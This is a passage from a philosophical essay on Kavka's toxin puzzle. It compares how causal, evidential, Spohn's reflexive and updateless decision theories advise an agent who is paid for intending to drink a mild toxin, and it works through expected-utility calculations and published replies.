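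At midnight, an evidential agent who will see her balance is in the same position as a causal agent: she foresees that she will refuse to drink, so she cannot form the intention to drink, and she would pay up to 970 units to be bound. Meacham similarly argues that an evidential agent facing transparent boxes would bind herself to taking one box before she sees inside. He also asks whether a theory recommends itself, meaning that following it is among the best ways to behave by its own standard, applied in advance. Neither theory does here, because by either one's standard before the scan, a firm rule of drinking whatever the balance shows is worth 980, while following the theory's own afternoon advice is worth 10.

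In the hidden-account version the theories part. On the figures used earlier, the chance of payment is 0.892 for drinkers and 0.108 for refusers:

Drinking: 0.892 × 1,000 − 10 = 882

Refusing: 0.108 × 1,000 = 108

Evidential theory recommends drinking, because the chance of payment given drinking exceeds the chance given refusing by far more than the 0.01 needed. But on the imagined record in which past winners drank less often than past losers, drinking would be worth about 101 and refusing about 209, so evidential theory would recommend refusing.

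An evidential agent can have a reason to avoid information, because what she should do depends on what she has seen. In an exercise in *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, the demon who filled the boxes threatens to reveal what is in the opaque one unless the agent pays £100,000. According to evidential theory, she should pay. If the demon's predictions are right 95% of the time, she expects £950,000 from taking one box unseen. If she looked inside, she would take both, and an agent who will take both can expect only about £51,000.

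Kavka's agent would have a similar reason to avoid checking her bank balance. Suppose that before midnight the bank offers to withhold the balance until the following evening. If she is going to see it, she will refuse the toxin, so she cannot intend to drink and her expected utility is 10. If it stays hidden and she will still have some doubt about what she intended, she can expect to drink, so she can form the intention and her expected utility rises to 980. She would pay the bank up to 970 units to withhold the balance, as much as she would pay for a binding contract, even though the bank adds no penalty for refusing the toxin. A causal agent would pay nothing, because she would refuse the toxin whether or not she saw the balance.

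### Eells's argument from self-knowledge

Evidential theory recommends drinking only if the act would give the agent evidence she does not already have. Eells argued that a rational agent who knows her own mind already has that evidence. In *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, Huttegger (2023) introduces the idea with an agent who feels a tickle in her little finger exactly when the predictor has put the million in the box. Once she has noticed whether the tickle is there, her choice of boxes is no further evidence about the million. Eells thought that sophisticated agents always have a metatickle, a proposition describing their own beliefs and desires that serves the same purpose as the tickle.

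Khan (2023), in *Metatickles and Death in Damascus*, states the argument in terms of probabilities. Let *A* be an act, *S* the relevant state of the world, *C* a common cause of both, and *T* the metatickle.

1. The common cause can influence what a rational agent does only through her beliefs and desires. Given those, its presence or absence makes no difference to how likely the act is, so P(*A* | *T* and *C*) = P(*A* | *T* and not-*C*).
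2. The agent knows her beliefs and desires, so P(*T*) = 1 and the equation reduces to P(*A* | *C*) = P(*A* | not-*C*).
3. Probabilistic independence runs in both directions, so P(*C* | *A*) = P(*C* | not-*A*). Her act is no evidence about the common cause.
4. The act was evidence about the state only because it was evidence about the common cause. That evidence has gone, so P(*S* | *A* and *T*) = P(*S* | *T*).

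Evidential theory then assigns the same probability to the million whichever act it is assessing, as causal theory does, and recommends taking both boxes.

The argument is harder to resist in the toxin puzzle than in Newcomb's problem. In Newcomb's problem, a critic can object that nobody knows what the predictor relied on, and that it may be something the agent cannot observe in herself. But the scanner reads an intention, which she can ordinarily observe by introspection. If she remembers the next afternoon what she intended at midnight, her chance of payment is 99% or 1%, and drinking does not alter it.

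| What she remembers about midnight | Drinking | Refusing |
|---|---|---|
| She intended to drink | 980 | 990 |
| She did not intend to drink | 0 | 10 |

Refusing is better by 10 in both rows, and evidential theory has arrived at the same dominance argument as causal theory.

Forgetting what she intended would not be enough to make drinking evidence that she will be paid. Suppose the agent cannot remember whether she had made up her mind to drink, but notices in the afternoon that she feels strongly inclined to. Because of this inclination, she may put the probability that she had the intention at 90%, which makes her chance of payment 0.892. If last night's intention can affect her act only through inclinations that she now notices, drinking gives her no further evidence, so refusing is worth 892 and drinking 882. For drinking to be evidence, she must be unsure of her midnight intention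 and also partly unaware of what is influencing her now.

Richard Jeffrey, who developed evidential decision theory, reached a similar result without relying on a common cause. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he proposed that people should make only ratifiable decisions, which are decisions that still look best on the supposition that one has finally made them. Suppose the agent has decided to drink and takes this decision as evidence that she had the intention, so that her chance of payment is 0.892. Drinking is then worth 882, while not going through with it would be worth 892, so the decision to drink is not ratifiable. If she has decided to refuse, her chance of payment is 0.108, and refusing is worth 108 against 98 for drinking, so the decision to refuse is ratifiable.

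Eells's argument also affects what an evidential agent can do at midnight. If she expects to know herself well the next day, she foresees that she will refuse to drink even with her balance hidden. She then cannot form the intention, and her expected utility is back to 10.

### Replies in favour of drinking

An evidential theorist who still wants to recommend drinking in the hidden-account version can question whether real agents have this much self-knowledge. David Lewis, whom Huttegger quotes, accepted that Eells had shown that Newcomb's problem cannot arise for a fully rational agent, if full rationality includes self-knowledge. But he pointed out that a theory of choice should also advise people who are only partly rational. Such a person's choices may be influenced by something besides her beliefs and desires, or she may be unable to tell how strong those are. Lewis was a causal theorist,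 and he meant this as a criticism of evidential theory, which he thought would advise such a person wrongly. Someone who thinks one-boxing is right can agree with Lewis that such people exist but deny that evidential theory advises them wrongly.

The description suits the toxin puzzle well. The next afternoon, the agent may doubt whether she formed the intention, and she may not know how much of her readiness to drink comes from last night's resolve. Even a slight doubt matters, because on the earlier figures evidential theory recommends drinking the toxin unless she is about 99.9% sure of her midnight intention. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds an objection from Paul Horwich, that a person may know her beliefs and desires without knowing how they produce her choice. She may even doubt that she chooses by maximising expected utility.

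Kavka's agent also has unusual confidence in the scanner, and might trust it above her own introspection. Huttegger accepts that Eells's argument can fail when the agent believes that the predictor knows more about how she decides than she does, but he argues that this belief puts her in an uncomfortable position. On his account, a person acts with integrity if her choice rests purely on her beliefs, her desires and the rule of choice she accepts. If her act is still evidence about the prediction after she has finished deliberating, she must believe that something else is influencing her act. She is then partly observing herself, as an outsider might, and not simply acting on her reasons.

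This weakens the recommendation to drink without refuting it, because the advice now depends on the agent's ignorance of herself and would be withdrawn if she understood herself better. It is odd to tell someone that she has a reason to make herself ill only because she is not quite sure what she was thinking the night before. A committed evidential theorist will answer that all advice depends on what a person knows, and that a small doubt about whether she has won a million dollars justifies a day's illness.

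Another line of reply accepts that self-knowledge would break the link, but denies that deliberation always leads to it. The philosopher Brian Skyrms modelled an agent who becomes more inclined towards whichever act currently looks better by evidential standards. As she becomes more certain of what she will do, the act becomes weaker evidence about the prediction. Applied to the toxin, the model has the awkward result that she never becomes certain she will drink. In a phrase of Skyrms's that Huttegger quotes, she is "never free of those nagging Eellsian doubts". Suppose that the gap in the chance of payment between drinking and refusing is 0.784 when she is evenly torn, and shrinks smoothly to zero as she becomes certain of either act. At first she leans towards drinking, because the gap is large. When it falls to 0.01, the two acts look equally good. If the gap is proportional to the product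 of the two acts' probabilities, this happens when she is about 99.7% sure that she will drink. If she became any surer, refusing would look better and she would lean back towards it.

Huttegger argues that she should not stop at Skyrms's point of indecision. The two acts look equally good there, but drinking is still evidence of payment, so she still has something to learn about herself. In his model, even the slightest further reflection moves her away from that point. She may lean towards drinking for a while, but as she continues to examine her own attitudes, the probabilities of payment given each act converge until they are equal. The acts then differ only in the illness, so she becomes certain that she will refuse.

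Khan tests how far this result depends on the details of the model. In problems with the mathematical structure of Newcomb's, deliberation reaches the same result however the agent's self-knowledge develops. The details do matter in Death in Damascus, where a man tries to avoid Death, who has predicted which city he will be in. Whichever city he leans towards, the other begins to look safer. The hidden-account toxin puzzle doesn't have this instability, because refusing is better by 10 whether or not the billionaire has paid, so it is among the cases where Huttegger's method works. *Metatickles and Ratificationism* (1986) objects that Eells's kind of deliberation would not always settle on the right act even if it removed every misleading correlation. This is a good reason not to treat evidential and causal theory as equivalent in general, but it gives the agent no reason to drink the toxin.

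One could also argue that rationality requires the link between intention and act, so the link is not just a misleading correlation. *The philosopher's paradox* argues for one-boxing on the ground that a rational person's intentions and other states of mind cohere over time. With the account hidden, the agent has learned nothing since midnight about whether she has been paid, so changing her plan might look incoherent. The coherence requirement explains why drinking and payment tend to go together across many people, but it does not show that drinking is still evidence of payment for someone who remembers what she intended. If coherence gives her a reason to drink, that reason is not evidential, and it would apply equally if she could see her balance.

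Finally, an evidential theorist can follow Eells and Jeffrey and accept that a self-aware agent refuses the toxin. Both wanted evidential theory to agree with causal theory about such cases, so they would count this as a success. On this view, the two theories give different advice in the hidden-account version only to people who do not fully know their own minds.

### Where the two theories agree and part

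The table uses the same figures as before. An agent "knows her own mind" if she remembers what she intended at midnight or is fully aware of what is motivating her in the afternoon.

| Situation | Causal theory | Evidential theory |
|---|---|---|
| Before midnight: a free pill that produces the intention | Take it | Take it |
| Before midnight, open account: highest price for being bound | 970 units | 970 units |
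| Before midnight: highest price for having the balance hidden | Nothing | 970 units if she will be unsure of her own mind, otherwise nothing |
| Afternoon, open account | Refuse | Refuse |
| Afternoon, hidden account, unsure of her own mind | Refuse (500 against 490) | Drink (882 against 108) |
| Afternoon, hidden account, knows her own mind | Refuse | Refuse |

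## A causal argument for drinking: Spohn's model of early decision

Causal and evidential theory both imply that Kavka's agent should refuse the toxin once she has seen her bank balance. Spohn argues that causal theory, properly applied, implies that she should drink it. He had been a committed two-boxer since 1976 and gave the usual explanation for why two-boxers end up poorer, which is that the predictor rewards irrationality. He later decided that this explanation was self-pitying and wrong.

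Spohn keeps the rule that an agent should choose whatever she expects to have the best effects, but he changes the account of what she is choosing. She makes a decision at a particular time, and the decision can have effects besides the act it leads to. Spohn first published the argument in 2003, applying it to the toxin puzzle, where he thinks it is more convincing, and then to Newcomb's problem.

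### Four diagrams of the same story

Spohn draws the puzzle as variables joined by arrows. An arrow normally means that one variable directly influences the variable it points to. His ordinary decision graphs contain acts and other events but leave out the agent's deciding. His reflexive decision graphs include it as a variable that covers her beliefs, her desires and the intention she forms from them. He draws two graphs of each kind for the toxin puzzle and marks the reflexive ones with an asterisk.

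| Graph | Arrows | When she decides | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| TP1 | drinking → illness; scanner's reading → reward | Not shown | Refuse |
| TP1* | decision → drinking → illness; scanner's reading → reward | After the scan | Refuse |
| TP2* | decision → scanner's reading → reward; decision → drinking → illness | Before midnight | Drink |
| TP2 | drinking → scanner's reading → reward; drinking → illness | Not shown | Drink |

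TP1 and TP1* give the standard causal account, and Spohn agrees that someone who has not made up her mind by midnight should not drink. But the billionaire asked for an intention formed before midnight, and TP2* describes someone who has formed one. Her decision causes both the scanner's reading, which brings the money, and her drinking the next day.

Every arrow in TP2* runs forward in time, so a causal theorist can use it without changing her principles. Deciding to drink is worth 980 and deciding to refuse is worth 10, so she should decide to drink. In Spohn's account, she drinks the toxin the next day without thinking about it any further, or at least tries to, since she may be unable to swallow it.

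TP2 contains an arrow from the drinking to the scan the night before. Spohn rejects backward causation and calls this a "shadow arrow", which remains when the graph leaves out the decision that caused both the scan's reading and the drinking. Someone who believed in backward causation would draw the same graph, and nobody would dispute that such a person should drink.

### How the backward arrow arises

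Spohn derives TP2 from TP2* by what he calls truncated reduction. Reduction removes a variable from a graph and adds arrows to account for the correlations that the variable produced. Truncation deletes every arrow that leads into an act, because an agent who is choosing what to do treats the act as hers to settle.

1. In TP2*, the decision influences both the scanner's reading and the drinking.
2. Removing the decision leaves the reading and the drinking correlated, so the graph needs an arrow between them.
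3. By the ordinary rule, this arrow would run from the earlier event to the later one, which means from the reading to the drinking. Truncation would then delete it, because it leads into an act, and the result would be TP1.
4. Spohn changes the rule so that the arrow always starts at the act, whichever event comes first. Truncation leaves it in place, and the result is TP2.

If the agent always does what she has decided, the chance of a positive reading in TP2 is 99% given that she drinks and 1% given that she refuses. The expected utilities are again 980 for drinking and 10 for refusing.

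Spohn defends the changed rule by arguing that the timing of an effect makes no difference to the causal structure. Suppose the scanner only makes a recording at midnight, and a technician analyses it the following evening. The result then comes after the drinking, so even the ordinary rule gives an arrow from the drinking to the result, and this arrow remains after truncation. The decision is a common cause in both stories, and Spohn thinks that both graphs should show it.

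A traditional causal theorist could agree that the two stories need the same treatment and delete the arrow from both, since drinking does not influence the scanner's result in either. Because symmetry alone does not justify drinking, the case for it rests on TP2*, in which the agent chooses a decision that does have two effects. TP2 only restates the result in a graph that leaves decisions out.

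Spohn's choice of common cause also lets him avoid Eells's argument from self-knowledge. Eells's common cause is a cause of the agent's intention, whereas in TP2* the common cause is the decision itself. Spohn accepts that a person knows her own state of mind when she decides, and his reflexive model gives that state a probability of 1. But he drops this certainty when he removes the decision from the graph, because she doesn't use her belief about what she will do to work out what to do.

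### The desire that causes cancer

TP2 links drinking to the prize without any causal influence between them, so Spohn may seem to have in effect adopted evidential theory. He answers with three versions of the smoking example. In the true story, smoking causes cancer, which is a reason not to smoke. In the smoking lesion, a gene causes both cancer and the desire to smoke. In Spohn's own variant, the desire to smoke causes cancer, but not through smoking.

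Spohn says a person with the gene should smoke if she wants to, because abstaining would not protect her. Truncated reduction gives the same answer. Removing the desire from the graph leaves an arrow from the gene to smoking. Truncation then deletes that arrow, so nothing connects smoking with cancer. In the variant where the desire itself causes cancer, removing it leaves an arrow from smoking to cancer. Spohn concludes that a rational person would not have the desire and so would not smoke.

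That conclusion assumes she can control the desire by reasoning. Someone who found herself with the desire might as well smoke, since the desire would harm her either way. Similarly, Spohn's argument about the toxin applies to an agent who can still decide before midnight. It gives someone who reaches the afternoon undecided no new reason to drink.

For Spohn, then, a correlation between an act and some other event matters only if the agent's decision causes both. Evidential theory has no such restriction. The two views also disagree about the open-account version, where evidential theory advises refusing and Spohn's advises drinking. In TP2* the agent decides before there is any result to see, and her decision is the only cause of her drinking, so she drinks whether or not she finds the million in her account. If the scanner misses her intention, which happens 1% of the time, she makes herself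 ill without getting the money.

### Whether being decided rules out second thoughts

Spohn's argument works only if TP2* describes a state that a rational person can be in, and he sets a high standard for being decided. A decided person intends to keep to the decision until it is time to act and to refuse to reconsider it, and does not even think that she might reconsider. In his example, a woman sincerely promises to marry her fiancé and two weeks later decides just as firmly not to. An observer can say that she decided twice, but she could not have expected the second decision when she made the first, because somebody who expects to decide again has not yet decided. Spohn's reflexive graphs therefore allow only one decision for each act.

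Kavka would agree with much of this, since he also holds that a plan to intend at midnight and drop the intention by morning is not an intention to drink. He and Spohn disagree about whether a clear-headed agent can rule out second thoughts. Spohn appeals to everyday experience. He often goes to bed with a plan and simply carries it out the next morning, and people decide on their holidays many months ahead.

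These examples show that people do decide well before they act. But a person who has booked a holiday usually still wants to go when the date comes, while Kavka's agent knows that by morning she will have nothing to gain from drinking. A closer parallel would be someone who rationally carries out a decision even though she knew, when she made it, that her reason for acting would lapse.

The payoffs give the agent no reason to avoid second thoughts either, since she would be 10 units better off if, to her own surprise, she didn't drink the toxin after all. So if being decided rules out reconsidering, that must follow from what a decision is.

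Spohn's research project at the University of Konstanz treats the timing of a decision as something a person can choose. In the toxin puzzle, this gives the agent an excellent causal reason to decide early if she can. But Kavka never denied that the intention to drink the toxin would be worth having, only that its value would enable her to form it.

### The dispute over deciding in advance

A commenter on the LessWrong post *reflexive decision theory is an unsolved problem* objected that Spohn assumes early decisions are possible without arguing for it. The commenter granted that causal theory would recommend taking one box if people could make such decisions, but said that the person standing in front of the boxes would then be acting as if under hypnosis and no longer deciding anything. The commenter argued that a person who has made a commitment still has to decide whether to go through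 with it, and that her earlier commitment is "nothing more than a suggestion".

Another commenter thought early decisions were obviously possible and posted a short program as proof. The program checks its memory for a stored decision about its current situation. If it finds one, it returns that decision, and otherwise it uses its usual decision theory. The critic answered that the objection was about human beings. The programmer replied that people often keep their commitments, and that occasional failures don't show that commitment is impossible, just as occasional irrationality doesn't show that nobody can be rational.

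The program does at least show that the idea is coherent. If it stored at eleven o'clock the decision to drink, it would output that decision the next afternoon, and a scanner that could read its memory would detect it at midnight. This works because the program doesn't recalculate in the afternoon. Kavka's agent can recalculate, and the billionaire has told her that she may change her mind, so she also needs a reason not to recalculate, or at least a settled habit of not doing so.

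In a further exchange, a traveller described resting at Alderford until the determination to cover 100 miles overcame fatigue, and offered this as a case of acting on an earlier decision. The critic replied that the traveller had actually made the decision at Alderford, and that people who swear they will do the dishes tomorrow often fail to. The critic also pointed out that the toxin puzzle is harder than these cases. Tired or lazy people abandon plans they still think best, but if causal theory is right about the afternoon, the agent who abandons her plan to drink is rational.

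If the comparison with hypnosis is fair, Spohn's agent resembles Schwarz's automaton, which traditional causal theorists already allow to drink. They and Spohn would then disagree only over whether firmly making up one's mind is a way of binding oneself or a normal part of deciding. Kavka's contract rules out hypnotists and outside incentives, but it can hardly rule out firmness of mind, since the billionaire is paying for an intention. This favours Spohn's reading, provided the agent can become firm by deliberating rather than by tricking herself.

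### The rule for later decisions

Reflexive models can contain several decisions at different times, so they need a rule for what is rational at each decision, given the others. In 2012 Spohn wrote of the general rule, "I don't know, and I think nobody knows." He did not think this gap affected the toxin puzzle. TP2* contains one decision and one act, and the ordinary rule of maximising expected utility is enough for such a simple model.

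Spohn's model is this simple only because he has excluded reconsideration. If the agent might decide again after checking her account, the model needs a second decision in the morning or afternoon, and whether she drinks depends on a rule the model lacks, one for choosing when a later decision is still to come. Under the widely accepted rule of sophisticated choice, she reasons back from the afternoon, as in the standard causal account, and cannot decide at midnight to drink. Under resolute choice, which the philosopher Edward McClennen championed, she adopts the best plan and carries it out, so she drinks. In *Dependency Equilibria*, Spohn acknowledges that his treatment of the toxin owes much to resolute choice, which he hoped to bring within his own theory.

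Spohn has kept working on the rule. In a later research proposal, *Application for a Koselleck Projekt*, he calls it the central problem for reflexive decision theory. He complains that existing approaches split a person into separate stages that pursue their own interests. He suggests that the person should instead assess which of her present and possible future points of view are better. He writes that learning usually improves a person's point of view, while forgetting and brainwashing make it worse. In *Reflective choice* (2025), he builds such assessments into a decision rule for agents whose beliefs or preferences may change.

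This approach could support either answer to the toxin puzzle. Overnight the agent learns whether the billionaire has paid, and if learning improves her judgment, she might trust her afternoon judgment and refuse to drink. She might instead prefer her midnight judgment, because she then considered the prize as well as the illness. Spohn describes this assessment as basically subjective and claims no objective standards for it. An agent who ranks her midnight judgment higher would then have a reason to keep to her decision to drink, but ranking it lower would not be a mistake.

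### Why the argument suits the toxin better than the boxes

In Newcomb's problem, Spohn likewise treats the agent's decision as a common cause of the prediction and the choice of boxes. But she usually learns about the boxes only after the predictor has acted. Spohn suggests that she may have been committed to taking one box all along without ever having thought about it, much as people believe there are no polar bears in Africa without having considered the question. When she deliberates in front of the boxes, she discovers this commitment. He admits this sounds strange and may be the weak part of his account.

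He adds that his account of the toxin puzzle does not share this weakness. The billionaire explicitly asks for an early decision and has a scanner to detect it, whereas in Newcomb's problem Spohn has to assume that the predictor somehow detects the agent's decision.

Viger, Hoefer and Viger offer a "friendly amendment" in *The philosopher's paradox*. They treat a decision as a process that extends from the predictor's interview with the player to her choice of boxes. The coherence of her beliefs, desires and other states of mind makes its stages a single process. The common cause is only the first stage, so the player need not have decided by the time of the interview and may change her mind several times afterwards.

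To explain why she cannot treat the final choice separately, they use the same comparison with a golf swing as Wapner, but their golfer has a strained shoulder. Stopping the swing as soon as the club has hit the ball would protect the golfer's shoulder whether the shot was good or bad, so dominance reasoning favours stopping. But a golfer who intends to stop keeps hitting bad shots.

However, the amendment helps more with Newcomb's problem than with the toxin puzzle. A predictor can use any early sign of how the process will end, so a player can win the million before she has decided. In the toxin puzzle, the scanner has to find an intention at midnight, so an agent who is still undecided then will be paid only by mistake, even if her deliberation will end in drinking. Spohn's original model, in which she has fully decided before midnight, fits the billionaire's terms better.

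Viger, Hoefer and Viger accept the argument for two-boxing in one situation, where the player falls ill and a friend whom the predictor never interviewed takes her place. By the same reasoning, someone who took over the agent's bank account and the choice about the toxin in the morning should refuse to drink. Viger, Hoefer and Viger think the original player is different because her psychology leads to both the prediction and her choice. If she had chosen otherwise, her earlier state of mind would have been different, and so would the contents of the box.

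This is harder to apply when the agent can see that she has the money. Viger, Hoefer and Viger agree with Neal that Gibbard and Harper's variant, in which the player looks inside the opaque box first, is incoherent, but that objection does not apply to the toxin puzzle. They also say that if players who defy the prediction were rare enough for the predictor to keep its record of accuracy, leaving the $1,000 would still be the best strategy, because people who would take it nearly always find the opaque box empty. The same argument would support drinking the toxin, but it concerns what kind of person is likely to win the million, and an agent looking at her bank balance already knows that she has won it.

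## Updateless theory: choosing the policy before the account is seen

Updateless decision theory recommends drinking the toxin even when the agent can see the million in her account. Unlike Spohn's argument, it does not require her to have decided the night before. In the afternoon she works out which policy would have looked best before the scan, and then follows that policy for the balance she sees.

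Wei Dai (2009), in *Towards a New Decision Theory*, proposed the idea on the forum LessWrong. Dai pictures the agent as a program. Its input consists of all its memories and sensory data, and its output is a decision. The world is a larger program that runs the agent's program, perhaps more than once, since a predictor who simulates the agent runs it too. For each possible output *Y*, the agent estimates how the world would go if her program returned *Y* for the input she has received. She then chooses the output with the highest value of

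Σ *P*<sub>*Y*</sub>(*E*) × *U*(*E*)

Here *E* is a complete history of the world, *P*<sub>*Y*</sub>(*E*) is the probability she gives that history supposing her program returns *Y*, and *U*(*E*) is its utility. An evidential theorist would first discard every history that conflicts with what the agent has seen. Dai omits that step, which is why the theory is called updateless. Histories where she sees something else keep their original weight, and they affect her decision whenever they depend on her output.

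Dai's main example is counterfactual mugging. A reliable predictor tosses a fair coin. On heads, the predictor asks the agent for $100. On tails, it gives her $10,000, but only if it predicted that she would hand over the $100 on heads. The coin lands heads, so paying now can only make her poorer. Before the toss, though, a policy of paying was worth 0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950 if the predictor is perfect, and a policy of refusing was worth nothing, so an updateless agent pays.

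The agent uses her earlier beliefs to choose between policies, but the policy she chooses can still respond to what she learns. In another of Dai's examples, a program guesses the colour of each ball drawn from an urn of five red and five white ones, and its best guesses are the ones ordinary updating would give. A guess made after one run of draws does not affect the score after a different run, so the other runs do not change which guess is best.

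### Four policies and two scanners

In the open-account version the agent may find that she has been paid or that she hasn't, and in either case she may drink or refuse. That makes four policies. The expected utility of each is

P(paid | policy) × (utility of its act if paid) + P(unpaid | policy) × (utility of its act if unpaid)

with the probabilities she had before the scan. Functional theory replaces these conditional probabilities with dependence on a decision function, but the arithmetic is similar.

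The values depend on what the scanner detects. In the first case, it detects with 99% accuracy whether she would drink once she had the money. The following table illustrates this case with the usual figures.

| Policy | Chance of payment | Utility if paid | Utility if unpaid | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drink if paid only | 99% | 990 | 0 | 980.1 |
| Drink always | 99% | 990 | −10 | 980.0 |
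| Never drink | 1% | 1,000 | 0 | 10 |
| Drink only if unpaid | 1% | 1,000 | −10 | 0.1 |

The best policy is to drink if paid and otherwise refuse. It beats "drink always" by a tenth of a unit, because it spares her the illness in the 1% of cases where the scanner errs and she isn't paid.

Kavka's billionaire is stricter and requires an intention to drink that does not depend on having won. Suppose the scanner reliably distinguishes this from an intention to drink only if paid, and counts the second as no intention. Then one row of the illustration changes.

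| Policy | Chance of payment | Utility if paid | Utility if unpaid | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drink always | 99% | 990 | −10 | 980.0 |
| Never drink | 1% | 1,000 | 0 | 10 |
| Drink if paid only | 1% | 990 | 0 | 9.9 |
| Drink only if unpaid | 1% | 1,000 | −10 | 0.1 |

"Drink if paid only" is now slightly worse than never drinking, because an agent who adopts it is paid only when the scanner makes a mistake, and then she also makes herself ill. "Drink always" is best by a wide margin, so an updateless agent whose intention the scanner has missed will drink the toxin even after seeing that she has not been paid.

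If she is unsure which kind of scanner the billionaire owns, she should plan for the strict one. Drinking when unpaid loses her only 0.1 units on average, whereas a conditional intention loses her 970 if the scanner is strict. "Drink always" is the better policy if the probability she assigns to the strict scanner is more than about 1 in 10,000.

Under the same rule, the agent should drink whether or not she has been paid, but one could reasonably find this recommendation attractive in the first case and absurd in the second. The paid agent who drinks still ends the day 990 units up, much like the hitchhiker who pays the driver and is alive to do it. The unpaid agent who drinks loses 10 units and gets nothing. She is like the person who hands $100 to the counterfactual mugger, giving something up for the sake of an outcome that did not happen.

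The wiki article *Updateless Decision Theory* defends losses of this kind with the example of a threat. Alice says she will hunt Bob down and beat him up if he steals from her. Once he has stolen something small, carrying out the threat only wastes her effort. But if Bob seldom steals from people who carry out their threats, Alice rarely has to do so, and the policy is worth having. Kavka began from a similar deterrence case. The unpaid drinker can use the same defence, since she drinks for nothing only once in a hundred times. The paid drinker can't, because she has to carry out her intention nearly every time it succeeds. Her policy is good only because the illness is so minor compared with the prize.

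Kavka's own agent can set the unpaid case aside, because she trusts the scanner completely.

### Choosing one act at a time

Dai's original rule finds the best output for one input at a time. In 2010 Dai noticed that an agent following this rule could fail to coordinate with herself, and revised it so that she chooses the whole policy at once. In the wiki article's example, someone tosses a coin, shows it to the agent and offers her $10 or $20. She gets nothing if her answer differs from the one she would have given had the coin landed the other way. If she expects that she would have said $10, she also says $10 under the original rule, but she always says $20 under the revised one.

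The same problem arises with the strict scanner. If the agent is sure that she would refuse to drink if unpaid, then in deciding what to do if paid, she compares 9.9 for drinking with 10 for refusing, and refuses. If she is equally sure that she would refuse if paid, then in deciding what to do if unpaid, she compares 0.1 for drinking with 10 for refusing, and refuses again. Each expectation supports the other, so she keeps a policy worth 10 when one worth 980 is available.

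The trap is easy to escape, because drinking when paid looks better if she gives even one chance in 9,000 to her drinking when unpaid. Under the more lenient scanner there is no trap, because drinking when paid is better regardless of what she expects to do when unpaid. Still, an updateless agent who chooses one act at a time could refuse Kavka's toxin, and only the revised rule recommends drinking regardless of what she expects of herself.

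### When drinking is the better policy

Let *d* be the chance of payment for someone who will drink once she has the money, and *r* the chance for someone who will refuse. With the lenient scanner, drinking is the better policy if

990*d* > 1,000*r*

so *d* has to be more than about 1% larger than *r*, as a proportion. A scanner that is equally accurate about both kinds of people meets this condition if it is right more than 50.25% of the time. With the strict scanner the drinker also has to drink when unpaid, and the condition becomes 1,000*d* − 10 > 1,000*r*. The two chances must then differ by more than one percentage point, which brings back the 50.5% threshold from the midnight calculation.

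The same one-point threshold applied to evidential theory in the hidden-account version. But there the gap had to remain after the agent took into account everything she knew in the afternoon, including her memory of her own intention. An updateless agent measures the gap from her standpoint before the scan, so neither seeing the balance nor remembering her intention can close it. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport 2025) explicitly treats memory as part of what an agent observes. Eells's argument from self-knowledge therefore does not change the updateless verdict.

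An evidential agent might pay to have her bank balance withheld. But with the lenient scanner, an updateless agent would pay up to 0.1 units, or $100, to see it, because she could then skip the toxin if she hasn't won. With the strict scanner, she would drink in either case, so seeing the balance is worth nothing to her.

The condition also shows how the advice could reverse. Both tables assume that people who will refuse in the afternoon can win only through the scanner's mistakes. But the scanner detects intentions, and a sincere intention may lapse overnight. If everyone who will refuse still intends at midnight to drink, a refuser's chance of payment is 0.99, the same as a drinker's. Refusing is then worth 990 and drinking 980.1, so updateless theory recommends refusing.

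Lapses have to be very common before this happens. If a proportion *k* of future refusers have the intention at midnight, their chance of payment is 0.01 + 0.98*k*, and refusing becomes the better policy only when *k* exceeds about 99%. This assumes that future drinkers always form the intention. If only half of them do, drinking is worth 0.5 × 990 = 495, while refusing is worth 402 if 40% of future refusers form the intention and 500 if half of them do. In general, a policy of refusing is better if it leaves her almost exactly as likely to have the intention as a policy of drinking would.

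The pill that produces the intention and leaves the agent free to choose again would have this effect. An updateless agent who had one would take it, collect the money and refuse the toxin, as a causal agent would, because she doesn't value follow-through for its own sake. She drinks in Kavka's story because she has no such pill, and because an agent who settles on refusing would almost certainly know it at midnight. If Kavka is right that no one can have the intention while planning to drop it by morning, *k* is close to zero for anyone who knows her own policy. It may be a good deal higher for people who know their own policy less well, which makes the case for drinking correspondingly weaker.

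The best policy does not require the agent to drink every time she is paid. Suppose she fell asleep at ten o'clock without deciding anything, and the scanner paid her by mistake. If she wakes up and remembers that she never decided, she should refuse to drink. Being willing to drink in that situation would not have helped her win, because she had no intention for the scanner to detect. Spohn gives the same advice to anyone who was still undecided at midnight.

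### Acting as one would have bound oneself

Meacham arrived at a very similar rule from the literature on binding. Having rejected the excuse that standard theories do badly only for agents who cannot bind themselves, he needed to show that some rule does better for those same agents. His example is cohesive decision theory, which tells an agent to do what she would have bound herself to do if she had been able to. It ranks complete strategies by

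Σ *c*(*w* : *strategy*) × *u*(*w*)

where *w* is a possible way for the world to be, *u* is the agent's initial utilities, and *c* is the probability her initial beliefs give to *w* if she acts on the strategy. She then performs whatever act the best strategy assigns to her present situation.

The colon can be read in two ways. On the evidential reading, *c* is the probability of *w* given that she follows the strategy, and on the causal reading it reflects what following the strategy would bring about. The readings can diverge, as in Meacham's example of a Newcomb predictor who made the prediction before the agent was born. No binding act of hers could have influenced the prediction, so even a causal theorist with unlimited powers of binding takes both boxes. In the toxin puzzle, the scan takes place some hours after the agent reads the contract. A strategy she followed from the evening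 onwards would cause the scanner's result as well as correlate with it, so both versions recommend drinking. One can therefore accept this part of updateless theory without accepting evidential reasoning.

Meacham distinguishes his rule from the ability to bind oneself. A cohesive agent needs no willpower or earlier commitment, and she need not have thought about her situation before she is in it. He contrasts this with McClennen's theory and with proposals by the philosophers Michael Bratman and David Gauthier, all of which depend on a plan the agent has already made. The contrast is less clear in Kavka's story, because the scanner has to find an intention at midnight and the agent will have done some planning by then. Even so, the rule recommends drinking in the afternoon because of how it ranks the strategies, not because she planned to drink, and she can redo the ranking from the beginning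 then.

Ferrero (2010), in *Decisions, Diachronic Autonomy & the Division of Deliberative Labor*, uses "binding" in a looser sense, for the way an ordinary decision governs later conduct. On his account, an agent who acts on a past decision remains in rational control and is not driven by a mechanism that the decision set off. An updateless agent is in control in this way too. She could refuse the toxin without being punished, but she drinks it because her theory recommends it, and Kavka's contract does not forbid this.

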